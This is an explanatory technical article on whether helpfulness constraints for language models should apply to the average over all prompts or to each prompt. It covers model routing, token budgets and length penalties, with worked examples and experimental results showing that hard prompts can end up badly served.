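# Average-case versus per-prompt constraints on how helpful a language model must be

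## What a helpfulness constraint applies to

A helpfulness constraint requires a language model's answers to stay good enough while its developer or operator reduces the computing time they take. Operators can do this by using a smaller model, training a model to write less, or sending easy requests to a model that uses less computing time and hard ones to a model that uses more. Any of these can make the answers worse, which is why designers impose the constraint. It may apply to the average over all requests, the average within each group of users, or each request individually. The choice matters because, under an average, good answers to easy requests can make up for bad answers to hard ones.

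A prompt is the text a user sends, and a response is the text the model returns. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Researchers therefore describe a model as a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response.

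A quality score is a number that represents how helpful a response is. For some tasks a program can compute it, for example by giving 1 for a correct answer to a sum and 0 for a wrong one. Most requests can't be checked this way, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts human or AI judgements of quality. In the usual method, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. This determines only the differences between scores because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and anyone who wants to set a minimum must first choose a reference point, such as the scores of a model already in use.

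Serving cost is the money, time or tokens used to produce a response. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write and that providers bill for. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for a leading model, and $0.20 and $1.20 for a small one. At those prices, a 600-token prompt with a 400-token response costs 1.5 cents on the leading model and 0.06 cents on the small one. Serving cost also depends on the length of the response, and many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In a machine translation experiment, *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) found that training a model to reason this way made its responses two to three times longer and raised a standard quality measure by 2 to 4 percentage points.

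### Cost as the objective, quality as the constraint

Write x for a prompt, y for a response, π for the policy, c(x, y) for the serving cost and q(x, y) for the quality score. The basic problem is then:

minimize E[c(x, y)] over policies π, subject to E[q(x, y)] ≥ b

E is the average over prompts x, drawn from the mix of requests that the service receives, and over responses y, drawn from π given x. The number b is the minimum allowed value of this average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses constraints of the same form, with thresholds b as minimum performance requirements and a single average over prompts and responses.

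It is also common to swap the objective and the constraint. *LACONIC* (2026) maximizes average reward subject to a limit on the average number of tokens. The limit is averaged over all prompts so that the model can use more tokens on olympiad mathematics, which needs them, than on simple arithmetic. A constraint on average quality allows the same flexibility, but there it lets the model give worse answers to hard prompts.

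Instead of imposing a constraint, a designer could minimize E[c] − w·E[q] with a fixed weight w. This is simpler to implement and often adequate, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that it is the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. The weight sets how much increase in c is acceptable per unit of quality q, but it doesn't directly set the level of quality. To reach a chosen level, the designer has to train, measure the quality, change the weight and train again.

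In one of their experiments, a classifier's average predicted probability for a certain class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts the weight, called the multiplier, during training reached 70% for 15 of 20 step sizes. It was also more accurate, at 84% against 74% for the closest fixed weight. The three researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a workable weight, so the result shows that searching can be wasteful, but not that it must fail.

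In other problems, a fixed weight does fail. If a problem is convex (roughly, if a blend of two solutions never scores worse than the average of their scores), a correct weight exists, although the designer still has to find it. Without convexity, there may be none. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the goal is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε smaller than 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. With a fixed weight on sin x, the minimum is at π/2 for any weight below 1 and at 0 for any weight above 1, and never in between. The language-model problem is convex if the designer may pick any policy, according to Li and colleagues, but not if the policy has to be a neural network.

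Stating a minimum level of helpfulness also makes designers more accountable, because outsiders can check whether the model meets it, and lowering it is a visible decision. Lowering the weight on helpfulness in a weighted objective also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. Still, a weight may describe the designer's aims better when helpfulness is a preference with no natural threshold. A constraint that holds on the training data can also fail on new data, though a weighted objective offers no more protection against that.

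### What the average runs over

The E in the constraint contains several nested averages. Let Q(x), the quality of prompt x, be the average of q(x, y) over the responses y that the policy would give to x. The average floor applies to the mean of Q(x) over all prompts. A designer could instead average over a smaller set, such as the prompts that one user sends in a month or the prompts from a group, such as the speakers of one language.

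Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use a similar nesting for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. They group repeated attempts by task, and tasks by business scenario. In their simplest example, one task makes up 75% of requests and succeeds with probability 0.2, while another makes up 25% and succeeds with probability 0.8. The average is 0.35, which matches neither task's success rate. In their measurements, further training raised one model's mean success on 104 banking-support tasks from 47.9% to 62.4%, even though the success rate fell on 28 of them. Some of these declines are probably noise, since only 46 of the 104 tasks changed by a statistically significant amount in either direction.

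For a given b, a floor at a finer level is always at least as strict. If every response scores b or more, then so does every prompt's average, every user's, every group's and the overall average. Meeting the floor at a coarser level doesn't guarantee meeting it at a finer one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, illustrate this with harm scores, where anything at or below zero counts as safe. If a policy's response to one prompt scores −10 and its response to another scores 5, the average is −2.5, so the policy is safe on average even though the second response is unsafe. The same arithmetic applies to helpfulness scores.

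Even if every prompt x has a floor on Q(x), Q(x) is still an average over responses to that prompt. Suppose responses score 0 or 1 and the floor is 0.9. A policy that answers a given prompt correctly nine times in ten meets the floor, but if a thousand people send that prompt, about a hundred get a wrong answer.

The gap is large in practice. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks and all 20 times on 10.93%, so on about 78% of the tasks the same request sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts and all 20 times on 47.53% of the tasks. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would almost never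 have succeeded 20 times in a row, so much of its failure must be concentrated in particular tasks. Requiring a minimum level of helpfulness on each prompt would catch that kind of failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats how repeatably an agent succeeds or fails on the same task as a separate property, called "outcome consistency".

Averages over a user's history raise a similar problem. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent with a 78.7% success rate completed all ten instances of only 40.6% of task types. If failures had been independent and equally likely on every task, that figure would have been about 9%. The failures cluster by task type, so someone who mostly does one type of task may get far better or worse service than the average.

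Designers often use averages because they could not enforce the constraint they wanted. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) first wrote down a safety requirement for every response to every prompt. They then replaced it with an average because guaranteeing safety for all possible responses is not straightforward with reinforcement learning. *Leash* (2025) makes the same substitution for a limit on response length. Designers can also use different kinds of limit within one system. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that runs on phones, limits the average resources used for reasoning but limits delay at the 95th percentile, so at most one request in twenty may exceed the permitted wait.

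### An aggregate floor and a per-question threshold

Model routing is a clear case of the average floor. A router is a component that decides which of several models answers each prompt. In the formulation of Elbakoury and colleagues, model i answers prompt x at cost c_i(x) with expected quality q_i(x), and the router sends x to model i with probability π_i(x). The policy is thus the router and the models taken together. The problem reads:

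minimize E[Σ π_i(x) c_i(x)], subject to E[Σ π_i(x) q_i(x)] ≥ Q_min

The average covers all traffic, and designers typically set its minimum, Q_min, at 95 to 99% of the leading model's quality. These percentages can be less strict than they sound. If the leading model is 99% accurate, requiring 95% of its score allows accuracy to fall to 94.05%, so the error rate can rise from 1% to 5.95%.

Elbakoury and colleagues describe the aggregate constraint as flawed. Suppose the leading model is always right, while a cheap model is right on 99% of traffic and wrong on the remaining 1%, all of which is one type of question about drug interactions. Sending everything to the cheap model meets a 99% target exactly but fails every person who asks that question. The researchers still use the aggregate constraint for most of their analysis, partly because papers on routing report their results against it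 and partly because it keeps the calculations tractable.

*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces PALU (performance-aware length updating), a method for shortening the reasoning that models write before answering. PALU minimizes a token budget L subject to R(q) ≥ C, where R(q) is the average reward over the model's responses to question q under that budget. The threshold C is the same for the whole dataset, 0.8 in the experiments, but each question must meet it separately.

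During training, the model answers every question eight times per pass through the data. PALU checks whether the share of correct answers from the previous pass was at least 0.8, which in practice means seven out of eight. If it was, the question's token budget shrinks by an amount that depends on how widely the lengths of the correct responses vary. Otherwise, the budget returns to the maximum of 16,000 tokens. This gives the model room to recover, but the threshold doesn't guarantee any level of quality, because accuracy on a question beyond the model's ability can stay below 0.8 throughout training.

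PALU cut the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 10,280 tokens to 3,537 across five benchmarks, while average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. Accuracy fell on one of the five, Minerva-Math, from 26.0% to 24.2%. These results are all on new questions, where the per-question check no longer applies.

### Stricter requirements

Four alternatives to the average floor restrict how far good cases can offset bad ones.

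- A chance constraint requires that at most a set share δ of cases fall below a set quality; in the safety version in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system must stay within safe states with probability at least 1 − δ.
- A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) requires that the average quality of the worst set share of cases, say the worst 5%, reach a set level.
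- A worst-group floor requires that the average quality of each named group reach a set level.
- A per-prompt floor requires Q(x) ≥ b for every prompt x separately.

A designer who also wants to prevent a prompt from getting an unhelpful response by chance has to constrain every response. *Saute RL* (2022) studies constraints of this type, which must hold with probability 1, and describes them as much stronger than constraints on an average or on conditional value at risk (CVaR).

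## How an average floor lets hard prompts go badly served

An average floor sets the minimum total quality of a policy's answers, but not how that quality is distributed across prompts. The optimal policy under this constraint may therefore give bad answers to a whole class of prompts.

### One multiplier for every prompt

The basic problem is to minimize E[c(x, y)] subject to E[q(x, y)] ≥ b. The standard way to solve it is to replace the constraint with a charge for falling short of b. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the quantity to minimize becomes:

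E[c(x, y)] + λ(b − E[q(x, y)]) = E[c(x, y) − λq(x, y)] + λb

The multiplier acts as a price: λ is the most extra cost that the solution will accept for one more unit of quality. For a given λ, the last term is a constant and the rest is an average over prompts. An average is smallest when every term in it is as small as possible, so the problem splits into a separate one for each prompt, as Elbakoury and colleagues show for routers. Each prompt x gets the response y that maximizes:

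λq(x, y) − c(x, y)

The value of λ depends on the traffic as a whole. If the cheapest responses already average b or more, λ is zero. Otherwise λ has to be just high enough for the average to reach b, and if two responses tie at that value, the policy randomizes between them. When a prompt has only two possible responses, a cheap one A and a better one C, the rule is to upgrade it from A to C if

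(q_C − q_A) / (c_C − c_A) ≥ 1/λ

The left side is the quality gained per unit of extra cost. The rule sets no minimum quality for an individual prompt. A prompt whose lower-cost response scores 0.20 gets a better one only if the gain per unit of cost meets the threshold shared by all prompts.

Developers often find λ during training. In *PROTEUS*, Bhatti, Vaddina and Birru (2026) trained a router to minimize cost subject to an average accuracy of at least τ. At intervals, they compared the average accuracy on a batch of 32 requests with τ, then raised λ by 0.4 times any shortfall or lowered it by 0.4 times any excess. This update uses only the batch average. The router achieved 100% "floor compliance" on two benchmarks, which means only that average accuracy reached the target at every target level they tested.

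Developers who train the language model itself usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as the model before training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a given λ, the best policy is then

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((λq(x, y) − c(x, y)) / β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy no longer always picks the response with the highest λq − c, but it makes such responses more likely than they were under the reference. A small β brings it close to the earlier rule, and a large β keeps it close to the reference.

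Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive this form with the roles swapped. They maximize a helpfulness reward subject to a cap on average harm, so their exponent is the reward minus λ times the harm. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reaches the same form and finds that the constrained problem has exactly one best policy. A single λ again applies to all prompts. Chittepu and colleagues estimate theirs by binary search on a small set of calibration prompts. The search works because average harm never rises as λ rises.

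Their calculation also applies to a quality floor. As λ increases, the average quality of the policy's responses to prompt x rises at a rate of Var(q)/β, where Var(q) is the variance of those responses' quality scores. If nearly all of the responses are equally poor, raising λ improves their average quality very little.

### A worked example

Suppose 90% of prompts are easy and 10% are hard, and the policy can give each prompt either a short or a thorough answer.

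| Prompts | Share | Short answer | Thorough answer | Extra cost per unit of quality gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | quality 0.90, cost 1 | quality 0.95, cost 4 | 3 / 0.05 = 60 |
| Hard | 10% | quality 0.20, cost 1 | quality 0.80, cost 41 | 40 / 0.60 ≈ 67 |

Short answers everywhere cost 1 per prompt and average 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.83. To meet a floor of 0.86, the policy has to add 0.03. It can do this in two ways:

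- Thorough answers to two thirds of the easy prompts add 0.9 × 2/3 × 0.05 = 0.03 and cost an extra 0.9 × 2/3 × 3 = 1.8, for a total of 2.8.
- Thorough answers to half of the hard prompts add 0.1 × 1/2 × 0.60 = 0.03 and cost an extra 0.1 × 1/2 × 40 = 2, for a total of 3.0.

The optimal policy improves answers that were already good and leaves every hard prompt at 0.20. With a multiplier of 60, the two answers to an easy prompt tie, since 60 × 0.90 − 1 and 60 × 0.95 − 4 both equal 53. For a hard prompt, the short answer scores higher, at 60 × 0.20 − 1 = 11, compared with 60 × 0.80 − 41 = 7 for the thorough one.

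Raising the floor helps hard prompts only once the easy ones can't improve any further. If every easy prompt gets a thorough answer and every hard prompt stays at 0.20, the average is 0.875, so any floor up to that level leaves all the hard prompts at 0.20. A floor of 0.90 still leaves 58% of them at that score. Peng and colleagues call this kind of offsetting "safety compensation" when the average concerns harm. In their experiments, training a model further against an average constraint it already met did not reduce its unsafe responses.

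If the thorough answer to a hard prompt costs 21 instead of 41, the policy upgrades hard prompts instead of easy ones. Raising quality on hard prompts now costs 20 / 0.60 ≈ 33 per unit, so the policy upgrades half of them, for a total cost of 2.0, and gives every easy prompt a short answer. The switch happens at a cost of 37, so a small change in cost can decide whether any hard prompts get the thorough answer. At 36, half of them do, and at 38, none do. Even at 21, the other half of the hard prompts stay at a quality of 0.20, because the policy stops upgrading answers once the average reaches the floor.

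A KL penalty makes the switch from short to thorough answers more gradual. Suppose the reference policy gives short and thorough answers equally often, the thorough hard answer again has a cost of 41, and β is 2. A multiplier of about 60.2 then meets the floor of 0.86. Half of the easy prompts and 12% of the hard ones get thorough answers, which raises average quality on hard prompts to only 0.27. This small improvement comes from the reference policy rather than the floor, and it would be smaller if the reference policy rarely gave thorough answers.

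### Low gain per unit of cost

In the example, hard and easy prompts differ in both quality and cost, but only the ratio of gain to cost determines which ones the policy neglects. How this ratio varies with difficulty depends on the task and has to be measured.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how the gain from using stronger systems varies with task difficulty. They took the recorded results of 16 public systems on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues that a model must fix, and treated the four weakest systems as a cheap option and the four strongest as an expensive one. They defined the gain on a task as the difference in success rate between the two groups, and its difficulty as the share of all 16 systems that failed. The rank correlation between difficulty and gain was −0.78, because even the strongest systems rarely solved the hardest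 tasks. Overall success was 5.4% when they sent the hardest quarter of the tasks to the strong systems, and 18.0% when they sent a random quarter. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the correlation was +0.26, and giving more effort to harder problems worked better there.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, explains why the pattern can go either way. He considers tasks with checkable answers and a fixed total number of attempts, and maximizes the number of tasks solved. This is the average-floor problem with the objective and the constraint swapped. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then after k attempts one more adds

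p(1 − p)^k

to the chance of solving it. For a task with p = 0.3, the eighth attempt adds 0.3 × 0.7^7 ≈ 0.025. For a task with p = 0.02, the first attempt adds only 0.02. The best allocation therefore gives the first task eight attempts before the second gets any. Tasks that almost always succeed need few attempts, tasks that almost never succeed get none, and those in between get the most. As the total budget grows, the peak moves towards harder tasks.

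On benchmarks that the model mostly solved in Bae's data, the best published rule that gives harder tasks more attempts achieved at least half of the possible improvement over equal attempts per task. On benchmarks that the model mostly failed, the same kind of rule achieved at most 13% of the possible improvement, even when Bae supplied the true success rates.

*CODA* (2026), a method for adjusting how long a model reasons, stops the reasoning when another token would improve accuracy too little to justify the extra computation. It assumes that, at any given length of reasoning, harder questions gain at least as much from continuing as easier ones. Under that assumption, an average constraint directs effort towards hard prompts. The assumption is reasonable for questions the model can solve with enough reasoning, but it fails for those it can't solve. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation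 for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), accuracy levelled off at a budget of about three because more computation helped neither the easy questions nor the intractable ones.

Under an average floor, the model is therefore likely to answer two kinds of prompt badly: those it could answer well only by doing much worse on its other objectives, and those it can't answer well at all. A stricter constraint could improve its answers to the first kind, but no constraint can make it answer the second kind well.

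### How little an average promises

The worked example has only two kinds of prompt, but a short calculation shows how badly an average can hide poor service in general. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1, their mean is at least b, and a share s of prompts scores below some threshold t. The prompts below the threshold contribute at most s × t to the mean and the others at most (1 − s) × 1. So b ≤ st + (1 − s), which rearranges to:

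s ≤ (1 − b) / (1 − t)

For b = 0.86 and t = 0.75, the limit is 0.14 / 0.25 = 56%. If 56% of prompts score just under 0.75 and the other 44% score 1, the mean is just under 0.86, so the bound can't be improved. So more than half of prompts can score below 0.75 while the average is 0.86. For the same average, up to 28% can score below 0.5, and up to 14% can score zero.

A higher floor lowers these limits. With b = 0.95, at most 20% of prompts can score below 0.75, and with b = 0.99, at most 4% can. But for a service that handles a million requests a day, 4% is 40,000 requests, and the bound allows them all to be the same type of question.

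These are worst cases, which require many perfect scores to offset the poor ones. If no answer can score above 0.95, as in the worked example, the limit for b = 0.86 and t = 0.75 falls from 56% to 45%. But the calculation depends on scores having a known maximum. Reward models often produce scores without one. A few very high scores can then offset any number of low ones, so the average alone doesn't limit the share of prompts below a threshold.

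### A router that averages within each class

An operator might reduce the problem by applying the constraint to smaller groups of requests. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a router that does this. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and time but damages some answers more than others. The router chooses among copies of one model at 2, 3 and 4 bits. It is designed to serve as many tokens as possible while keeping the average damage within a limit for each class of request, such as a type of task or a range of prompt lengths.

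For class g and copy a, let ℓ_ga be the predicted damage, τ_g the budget and x_ga the number of requests that the router sends there. The constraint is:

Σ_a (ℓ_ga − τ_g) x_ga ≤ 0

A request with damage below the budget contributes a negative term, which offsets the positive term from a request with damage above the budget. Huang and colleagues intend this, because the constraint applies to the class average. Counting only the positive terms would prevent the offset, but they point out that it would define a different problem.

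They tested the idea on 88 prompts with the model Qwen3-30B-A3B and a single damage budget of 0.1513. Damage is the rise in negative log-likelihood, which increases as a model assigns lower probability to the correct text. The 4-bit copy's average damage was 0.0513 and the 3-bit copy's was 0.1832, so using the 3-bit copy for every prompt would exceed the budget. The 3-bit copy's median damage was only 0.1387, but a minority of fragile prompts raised its average. For a tenth of the prompts, the damage was about 0.41 or more, at least 2.7 times the budget.

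A mixture that ignored the differences between prompts could send 76% of them to the 3-bit copy and still meet the budget on average. About 8% of all prompts would then suffer damage at least 2.7 times the budget. The router predicted which prompts were fragile, so it could send 85% to the 3-bit copy at the same average damage. Its estimated speed was 1.284 times that of the 4-bit copy alone, compared with 1.253 times for the mixture. Good prediction can thus reduce the harm that an average permits, although the constraint doesn't require this.

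Huang and colleagues repeatedly calibrated the router on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. Even the average stayed within the budget in only about 35 to 50% of these splits. The study is small and estimates speed from a model instead of measuring it in a running service, but it shows that a constraint on a class's average can leave some prompts in that class badly served, just as a constraint on all traffic can leave some classes badly served.

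### An average token budget

Offsetting can also work in favour of hard prompts. Under an average token budget like that of *LACONIC*, tokens saved on easy prompts can be used on hard ones. In the worked example, suppose the thorough hard answer costs 21 and the policy may spend an average of 2.8 per prompt. The policy with the highest average quality then gives thorough answers to 90% of the hard prompts. Under an average floor of 0.86, only half of them get thorough answers, because giving more would cost money and the floor doesn't require it.

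When the thorough answer to a hard prompt has length 41, a token budget of 2.8 produces the same policy as the quality floor of 0.86. Two thirds of the easy prompts get polished answers, and every hard prompt gets an answer of quality 0.20. Limiting tokens instead of setting a quality floor doesn't protect hard prompts by itself, because they benefit only if they gain more quality per token than easy ones.

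In training, *LACONIC* penalizes each response by λ · max((L − B)/B, 0), where L is its length and B is the budget. The multiplier λ rises when the average length of a batch is above B and falls when it is below, so short answers to easy prompts reduce the length penalty for every prompt. But whenever λ is above zero, only responses longer than B are penalized, so most of the pressure falls on prompts that need long answers. The penalty is zero below B because an earlier version, which also rewarded responses for being shorter than B, drove the model to extremely short, useless outputs.

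Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a budget of 2,000 tokens did not shift tokens towards hard problems. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, the average response shrank from 8,140 tokens to 3,976. On the easier MATH set, it shrank from 3,019 to 1,556. The average AIME response was 2.7 times as long as the average MATH response before training and 2.6 times as long afterwards. Accuracy fell by 4.0 percentage points on AIME, from 38.8% to 34.8%, and by 0.3 points on MATH. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it fell by 10.6 points on AIME and 2.2 on MATH.

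The token budget may not have caused all of the loss on AIME. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a length penalty also lowered AIME accuracy, to 29.6%. Training limited responses to 4,000 tokens, well below what the model had been using on AIME problems, and this may have contributed to both declines. *LACONIC* lists the global average as a limitation because it may not capture what particular prompts need.

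### The case for the average floor

The main argument for an average floor is efficiency. No other policy with the same cost delivers more total quality, so any rule that protects particular prompts must either cost more or give up quality elsewhere. Elbakoury and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of request and enough money to upgrade one of them. An upgrade would raise quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on the first type or from 0.81 to 1.00 on the second. If every request must reach 0.80, the money goes to the first type, for a gain of 0.01. If upgrades are ranked by gain per unit of cost, it goes to the second, for a gain of 0.19. The first choice is hard to justify unless 0.80 marks a real difference in usefulness.

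The argument for an average floor is stronger when everyone sends a similar mix of prompts. Each user then gets some poor answers to hard questions but better answers to easy ones, and does best overall under the policy with the highest average. An average floor also avoids a weakness of strict per-prompt floors, which can spend money on prompts that the model will fail anyway.

The efficiency case for an average floor is weak when spending is held fixed, and stronger when the operator could save the money or use it for something better. In the worked example where a thorough answer to a hard prompt costs 41, giving thorough answers to all hard prompts and short ones to all easy prompts costs 5.0. The average is 0.89, and no prompt falls below 0.80. The policy that maximizes the average for the same money reaches 0.8945 but leaves 67.5% of hard prompts at 0.20. Few people would accept that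 for a gain of 0.0045. But an operator who needs an average of only 0.86 can spend 2.8, and going up to 5.0 would cost 79% more.

One objection is that the argument treats every unit of quality as equally valuable. Moving twelve easy prompts from 0.90 to 0.95 counts the same as moving one hard prompt from 0.20 to 0.80. If, say, an answer is usable only above 0.75, improving the easy prompts produces no new usable answers, while improving half of the hard prompts makes another 5% of traffic usable for an extra cost of 0.2. A defender of averages can reply that averaging a better measure of usefulness would solve the problem. That is right in principle, but reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so they give little reason to believe that a gain on one prompt is worth the same as an equal gain on another.

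Designers can also change how a score combines quality and delay. In *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026) study routers that choose between providers of the same tool, such as web search, by scoring each provider's quality and subtracting a penalty for delay. With a weight of 0.4 on quality and 0.6 on delay, an immediate but nearly worthless answer of quality 0.1 scores 0.04, which beats the −0.34 scored by the slowest answer, of quality 0.65. Their method instead divides quality by 1 + delay/L, where L is a reference delay, so an answer of almost no quality scores almost nothing however fast it is. On a question-answering test where providers differed greatly in quality, this improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points over a router that adapts to load.

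Applying the ratio to cost in the worked example, with L = 20, selects thorough answers for all hard prompts and short ones for all easy prompts. The ratio rewards proportional improvement, such as the fourfold gain from 0.20 to 0.80. It therefore makes sense only for scores with a true zero, and it doesn't guarantee a minimum either.

Failures also differ in their consequences. A wrong answer about the format of a log message matters less than one that deletes customer records, but an unweighted average counts them equally. In a study by He and colleagues, a small model predicted how serious a failure on each software task would be, and the most serious quarter of tasks went to the strong systems. Success on high-consequence tasks was 51.1%, compared with 19.4% when the tasks for the strong systems were picked at random. Overall success was nearly the same, at 18.4% compared with 18.0%.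 An operator can account for consequences within an average by giving serious tasks more weight. This doesn't specifically protect hard prompts, because consequence had almost no correlation with difficulty.

Another objection is that users can't make up on easy prompts what they lose on hard ones if they mostly send hard prompts. Elbakoury and colleagues expect this to be common. For example, a router that learned mainly from majority-language text is more likely to misjudge requests in a minority language, so its failures affect the same speakers each time. An operator can't answer their complaint by pointing to better service for other users.

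Finally, the efficiency argument assumes that the operator knows how much each prompt would gain, but operators rarely do. He et al. tried to predict the gain from the text of software issues, and found that neither asking models nor training predictors was reliable. Elbakoury et al. consider a router that can't tell requests apart. If a cheap model is right 90% of the time and an expensive one 99%, the router must send 88.9% of traffic to the expensive model to average 98%. At a price ratio of 25 to 1, this cuts the cost by only about a tenth. An average floor still allows some prompts to be served badly in such cases, but without much of the saving that was supposed to justify it.

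## Evidence of uneven service in trained and deployed models

The calculations so far describe the best possible policy under an average floor. Training only approximates that policy, so experiments are needed to find out whether real models neglect hard prompts. The most direct evidence comes from training models to reason more briefly, because researchers often report accuracy on easy and hard problems separately. Changes to deployed products and a study of how models answer different kinds of users provide less direct evidence. None of this work compares an average floor with a per-prompt floor, so it can show that service is uneven but not how much a per-prompt floor would help.

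### How a length penalty works

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model answers each prompt several times, typically 8 or 16, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Without a length penalty, a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A uniform penalty changes the score to:

correct − w × length

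The weight w, like a single multiplier, penalizes length at the same rate on every prompt. A global budget, like that of *LACONIC*, penalizes only length beyond a set limit.

*LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO can distort the length penalty, because it divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If every response to a prompt is wrong, the scores differ only by length, and the penalty's weight, w, cancels out. Suppose four wrong responses contain 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens. However small w is, the shortest scores 1.34 standard deviations above the average and the longest 1.34 below it. Training then pushes the model to stop reasoning sooner on prompts it can't yet solve, which may be the ones that need longer reasoning. Some methods avoid this by penalizing length only in correct responses.

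### Accuracy on easy and hard problems

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, trained three models with GRPO, once with and once without a uniform length penalty. *CODA* includes the same comparison for three other models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on AIME 2024. The last column is for selective methods, which put less pressure on hard prompts. The method is implicit compression regularization (ICR) in the first three rows and CODA in the rest.

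| Model | GSM8K, no penalty | GSM8K, uniform penalty | AIME, no penalty | AIME, uniform penalty | AIME, selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (Wang and colleagues) | 96.1 | 93.3 | 61.9 | 43.8 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (Wang and colleagues) | 96.1 | 94.8 | 66.4 | 54.6 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B (Wang and colleagues) | 92.3 | 91.2 | 47.7 | 46.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (*CODA*) | 90.9 | 91.3 | 25.8 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
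| Qwen3-8B-Base (*CODA*) | 92.5 | 92.5 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base (*CODA*) | 94.0 | 93.7 | 40.0 | 37.1 | 40.8 |

With a uniform penalty, AIME accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by between 1.7 and 18 points, while GSM8K accuracy fell by less than 3 points or not at all. A single AIME result is weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems. In the *CODA* experiments, each model answered each problem eight times, so the 8B model's 4.2-point drop amounts to ten of 240 answers. Six results in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they come from two research teams and fairly small models.

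The accuracy loss seems to depend partly on how much the penalty shortens hard answers. On Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut the average AIME response by 49%, from 8,636 tokens to 4,444. On the DeepSeek model, it cut AIME responses by only 15% and GSM8K responses by half, and accuracy fell little on either benchmark. So a penalty with one weight can shorten answers to easy prompts more than answers to hard ones, probably because the easy answers contain more reasoning that the model can safely drop.

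Wang and colleagues also tracked the correlation between length and correctness among responses to the same prompt. It began negative, meaning shorter responses were more often right and the model had room to shorten its responses. The correlation rose towards zero as training continued, and models trained with heavier penalties lost accuracy faster. The researchers treat a positive correlation as a sign that a model has begun to reason too little. But they average the correlation over a batch of prompts, so it can be positive for some prompts while the average is still negative.

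On Qwen3-4B, the penalty raised the error rate from 4.0% to 6.7% on the easy problems in GSM8K and from 38% to 56% on the hard problems in AIME. The increase was larger on AIME in percentage points, but larger on GSM8K relative to the starting error rate (about two thirds, compared with about half). For a constraint on quality, the absolute change is the relevant one because it determines how far a prompt falls below its floor.

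A global budget also reduced accuracy unevenly. Wang and colleagues tested a penalty with a fixed threshold of 4,096 tokens on Qwen3-4B, and accuracy fell more on AIME (from 61.9% to 54.8%) than on GSM8K (from 96.1% to 94.5%).

A stricter version of a global budget is a cap that cuts off every training response at the same length. Wei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed length reward and a cap of 4,000 tokens. After training, its accuracy had fallen from 53.7% to 37.7% on AIME 2024 and from 93.5% to 88.9% on the easier MATH set.

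Other results in the same paper suggest that the cap caused much of this. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model under the same cap, with a reward only for correctness, lowered its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 51.9% to 44.6%. With an equally weighted length reward added, accuracy fell only to 48.1%. The 4,000-token cap was far below the model's usual AIME response of about 13,000 tokens, so it would have cut off much of the reasoning that hard problems need.

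### Scaling the penalty by solve rate

A developer can set a separate length penalty for each prompt instead of a shared one. GRPO already produces each prompt's solve rate (the share of its responses that are correct), which indicates how hard the prompt is for the current model and can be used to set the penalty.

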